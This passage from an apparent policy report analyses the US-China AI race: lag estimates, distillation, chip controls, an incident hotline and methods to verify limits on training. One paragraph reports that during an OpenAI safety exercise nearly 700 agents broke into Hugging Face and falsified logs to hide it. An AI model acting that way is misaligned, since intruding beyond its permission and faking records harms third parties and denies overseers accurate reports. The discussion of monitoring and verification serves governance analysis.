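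Even the leak did not reveal the programme clearly. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States questioned this in 1980, but some Western scientists found it plausible, because anthrax occurs in livestock and can infect people who eat infected meat. In 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible. A team of American and Russian researchers then mapped where the victims had been on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and animals had died further along the same line. It had taken more than 13 years to settle what happened on one day in a large city, whereas American analysts had needed about a year of satellite photographs to establish that the missile gap did not exist.

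Western governments learned the scale of the programme after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the network. British and American experts visited some of its sites in 1991 and saw enough to believe him. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits in 1992, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, partly because Russia demanded access to Western drug companies in return. Western inspectors never entered the Russian armed forces' own biological laboratories. The convention still has no inspectors. Its members spent years drafting a protocol to introduce inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose defence work and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

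## The AI competition of 2025 and 2026

AI development is only partly visible from outside. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, just as they can a missile silo. But as with a germ laboratory, they can't show what work is being done inside, such as whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A trained model is also easier to move than any weapon in the earlier cases, because it is a file that fits on a portable drive.

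### How far behind the followers are

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run and modify the models. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that two open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so these figures also roughly indicate how far China is behind the United States.

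Researchers estimate such a lag by comparing dates. If a follower's model scores 60 on a test in September, and the first model to score 60 came out in May, the lag is four months. The estimate depends on the test, and a company that trains its model to do well on familiar tests will look closer to the frontier than it is. The same lag is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Four months is a gap of 5 points on an index that rises 15 points a year, and 10 points if the index rises twice as fast.

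A bigger problem is that the dates are for public releases. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. If a leader keeps its models in-house for three months longer than its follower does, a measured lag of four months is really seven.

Even seven months is much shorter than the four years the Soviet Union took to match the American atomic bomb with the help of a stolen design.

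### How know-how gets out

American companies publish much less about their best models than they did in 2017, when Bostrom wrote about openness. Some Chinese companies publish more. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step, and a paper on how it had trained the model, so American engineers could learn from a Chinese laboratory.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without learning everything about how to make one, and the developer can't take the weights back. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) studies how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, and classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has called for an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

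Distillation requires only access to a model's answers, so it works even when the model's weights are unpublished. In early 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. In September, in material accompanying a paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers said they had not done so deliberately, but that the web pages in their training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's evidence came from its own account records, which outsiders can't easily check.

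Distillation can bring a follower close to what a leader has released, but it can't copy a model that nobody outside the company can use. A leader that keeps its best model in-house therefore both protects its know-how and hides its capability. The race models treat these as separate choices, but AI companies often make them together.

Rivals can learn about unreleased work through theft and recruitment. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. His lawyers had argued that the documents were not secret because thousands of employees could open them. Staff who change jobs legally also take experience with them. Barnett notes that relatively few people can advance the frontier of AI, so rivals might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret programme.

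### What chip controls hold back

According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Limits on chips therefore restrict who can build such a model far more than who can use a copy.

The United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, told Congress that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, as Gulf News reports in *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The American government had also recently barred Chinese companies from renting high-end chips in third countries, which reportedly slowed some Chinese models. Alibaba says it is training its next model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using chips from Huawei. Beijing has proposed its own export controls on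 Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained with sensitive data.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. He also said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 processors, the best they can get under licence, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The low orders could mean that the Chinese are determined to build their own chips, or that they already get better ones by other routes.

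Chip controls can make AI development easier or harder for governments to monitor. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that concentrating chips in fewer countries makes an agreement easier to verify, because fewer governments have to take part. But smuggled chips may leave no customer records, unlike chips rented abroad. If the controls push Chinese developers towards smuggling and domestic chips, the United States may slow them down but know less about what they are doing.

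Better training methods also weaken the controls. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years at the slow rate and 28 at the fast one. Because the range is so wide, governments have little idea how long the controls will work.

### What each side can see

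Chinese openness gives the United States better information about Chinese AI capabilities than China has about American ones. The US government can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it on its own computers. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found them behind American ones. China can study the leading American models mostly through their public interfaces, and several American companies try to keep Chinese users out.

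Neither side can easily test models the other has not released, and a side that sees accurately what a model can do may still misjudge who controls it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. A company that demonstrates a new model may therefore alarm a government that mistakes it for a weapons programme.

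Experts interpret the gap between the United States and China in ways that fit different race models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, says President Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more room to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A country that feels secure in its lead can exercise some restraint. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Both could be right, because Chan is describing how the gap looks to the United States and McGuire is describing how it looks to China.

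Developers don't always know what their own systems are doing. From 11 to 13 July 2026, during a safety exercise at OpenAI, nearly 700 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Models of technology races in which rivals watch each other assume that each side at least knows its own actions.

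### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match that commitment.

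Fudenberg and Koh suggested using outside evaluators to make pacing easier, but much depends on what the evaluators may tell anyone beyond the company. If they report only to the company, its rivals learn nothing. The pledges cover two American companies, and a Chinese official would have little reason to rely on evaluators an American company chose.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay on 22 November that people could lose control of AI and called for a change from the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in response. President Trump calls the technology "almost completely good" but says it needs watching. He opposes any international regulation that would control or stifle it.

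### A channel for accidents

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, mainly through officials who negotiate trade. The first dialogue was held during trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls them the "China-US AI Dialogue".

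United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, says China and the United States had confirmed 27 November as the date of their next AI dialogue. It remains unconfirmed whether they met that day. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα* says they are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December.

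Bessent said on 10 November that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

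The governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Chan expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo also thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

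Chinese proposals go further. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian, calls for common definitions of serious risk and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It also calls for consequences for a side that fails to report, and a say for more countries. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

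The channel is mainly a safeguard against war by misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government would convince the other that an AI agent inside its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A phone call may not be enough because a guilty government would give the same assurance, a problem Fearon identified with claims of strength.

Suppose the victim thinks that one in ten such intrusions is deliberate. A denial alone leaves the estimate at 10%, because a guilty government would deny it as readily as an innocent one. If the other side also sends records that an innocent government can always provide but a guilty one could fake only one time in five, the estimate falls to about 2%. The records would need to be convincing, though, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify theirs. Detailed records might also reveal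 how the system works. And a government can't warn anyone during the days before the company learns that its agents are responsible.

The Shenzhen meeting produced a looser understanding about weapons. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but this did not appear in any written statement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese side said only that the technology should stay under human control. The article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or just the whole operation. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, given that outside observers can't tell from a missile whether a person approved its launch.

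### What inspectors could verify

An agreement to slow down would need much more than an incident channel. Scher and Thiergart, writing for the same institute as Barnett, consider how the United States and China could verify that both are obeying a limit on the size of training runs when either might use its full state resources to cheat.

The first task is to find the chips. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Another method is to time each chip's replies to signals from servers around the world. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This method needs no visits, but a state that extracted the chip's secret key could make a computer elsewhere reply in its place.

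Inspectors then have to establish what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a register of its work to show that it has too few hours left for a forbidden run. A hypothetical centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If a forbidden run takes 2 million, the centre has to account for just over 72% of those hours. But developers are learning to train one model across many sites. If ten such centres could split the run, each would need to hide only 200,000 chip-hours, so each would have to account for more than 97% of its hours.

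To check the register, inspectors could rerun part of the recorded work and see whether they get the same result. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. A less intrusive method is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but not to the code. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers likewise covered what each side could check from outside.

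A state might also want to test its rival's models. If both sides approved a test, secure hardware could run it without revealing either side's secrets to the other, but existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Tests also cannot yet reliably establish many of the properties that matter.

Most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart describe still needed years of research when they wrote. They conclude that verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, because physical access can replace much of the missing technology. But their conclusion assumes strong political support, and the history of arms inspections suggests that access is often the hardest thing to get. Barnett expects particular difficulty with military sites that contain AI chips, where inspectors might learn about much more than AI.

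As a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This is easy to check, but it would end the ordinary uses of those chips.

Barnett rates how hard it would be to undo the changes that could make restraint impossible to enforce.

| Change | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|
| States refuse inspections | Reversible |
| States learn to deceive the monitoring of chips | Reversible |
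| Too many chips spread to unknown places | Difficult |
| Training across many small sites becomes practical | Difficult |
| Better methods cut the computing power needed | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |

The last change matters even if the developer never releases the model. A government that deleted every copy could not prove this to a rival, because the weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte. Inspectors would have to watch every small group of chips that could run a hidden copy. Some danger would therefore remain after both sides had stopped, contrary to what Fudenberg and Koh assume in *Racing to Ruin*, and each side could suspect the other of secretly using a copy.

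### Threatening to sabotage a leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that fear can restrain states that don't trust each other. If one state tries to gain lasting dominance through AI, its rivals can disrupt the project by hacking its systems or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. Each state should therefore expect such an attempt to fail.

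The best argument for this approach is that governments can adopt it without a treaty or trust in each other's promises. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, so the threat of attack can deter a project that rivals can see, as in Debs and Monteiro's model.

The threat of sabotage works less well when states cannot see each other's progress clearly. Satellites can show the construction of a data centre but not a new training method that makes existing chips far more productive. The threat also gives the leading state a reason to bury its data centres or spread the work across many sites, which would make its progress harder to see. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise the need for transparency, but a state that discloses its projects also helps its rival choose what to attack.

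Patell and Guest consider whether a leader could instead persuade its rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them. They see two main difficulties. A leader that would suffer for breaking its promise today may suffer little for it once AI has made it much richer and stronger. And a government that means its promise may be replaced by one that doesn't, or may change its mind when it is close to dominance.

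They are more hopeful when the rival is unsure about the threat. Suppose a rival would attack if it saw more than a 15% chance that the United States would destroy it. The rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can provide the power to do this, a 50% chance that the Americans will get it first, and an 80% chance that they would use it. The combined risk is 20%, so the rival attacks. If the Americans can lower its estimate that they would use this power to 50%, the risk falls to 12.5% and the rival holds back, even though they haven't proved that they are harmless.

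One option Patell and Guest list is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules American models follow. A rival would still have to verify that the models in military use followed the same rules, which is again the problem of testing the right model. Better information about capabilities wouldn't solve it either. In this example, learning that the Americans were certain to get such power first would raise the risk from 12.5% to 25%.

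### Racing on, locking down or denying the race

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argued in 2025 for racing towards clarity about what AI can do. The history of arms control gives this idea some support, since governments can't easily agree to limit a technology when they don't know what it can do. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers only after they had built large forces and could count each other's. But clarity may come too late, as it did in the talks on multiple warheads. In a race that might end in disaster, both sides also face the danger while they learn how large it is.

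Others want to protect the American lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American laboratories needed far better security, partly because a comfortable lead would give them time for safety work. This applies Bostrom's argument about slack to national policy. Scher and Thiergart accept that the government could regulate frontier development at home without an international agreement, at least in the short term, if chip controls and strong security preserved the American lead.

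Followers are only four to seven months behind, so the leader would have little time for safety work, though better security might lengthen the lead. The lead would help only if the leader spent it on safety. But Patell and Guest fear that a secretive leader with a long lead could provoke an attack.

Some critics doubt that AI competition is a race with a finish. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to change economies over decades as organisations learn to use it, and they expect no single invention to decide a winner. If they are right, coming second does a country little harm, and a few months' lead matters much less than how well a country uses the AI it has. Patell and Guest also think it far from clear that AI could give one state lasting dominance, because that state would have to limit its rivals' retaliation, including nuclear retaliation,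 to a level it could tolerate.

This disagreement matters for policy on openness because, in the race models, enmity is low when losing does little harm, and disclosure is then more likely to make the race safer. But governments act on what they believe, so American and Chinese leaders may cut precautions if they think the winner will dominate, even if the critics are right.

### Which models fit the facts

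The short lag fits the models of close races, in which both sides are tempted to cut precautions, but it doesn't show that anyone has done so because of a rival. The lag also seems to stay short partly because followers learn from what leaders release. Armstrong and colleagues give each team a fixed capability, so a leader in their model can't raise its rival's capability along with its own. Stafford and colleagues come closer by letting states gain knowledge over time, but that knowledge doesn't depend on a rival's releases either.

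Information about AI models is public only for those that have been released. None of the formal models described earlier includes both public and private information in the same race. This mix could lead to a mistake like Compton's about the German bomb project in 1942. An American laboratory that sees a Chinese model four months behind its own latest release might assume that an equally good or better one is still hidden.

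Decisiveness appears to differ between countries and companies. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. A lead that lasts for years suggests that luck matters little between the two countries. But the lead has passed repeatedly from one American company to another, so luck may matter much more among them. The same disclosure could therefore affect a laboratory worried about a domestic competitor differently from a government worried about China.

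It is also unclear whether each government fears its own project enough to stop if the other did, as in *Racing to Ruin*, or would prefer to continue alone, as in Gan's model. Trump's description of the technology as almost completely good suggests he has little fear of the American project. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the Chinese government says it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and is willing to keep talking to the United States. Neither position shows whether that government would halt its most advanced projects if the other did.

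Companies could fairly easily help researchers measure how far internal models are ahead of public ones by publishing the date each model finished training and its test scores at that point. This would not reveal how the models were built. Researchers could then tell how much of the four-month lag reflects a difference in ability and how much comes from companies' decisions about when to release models.
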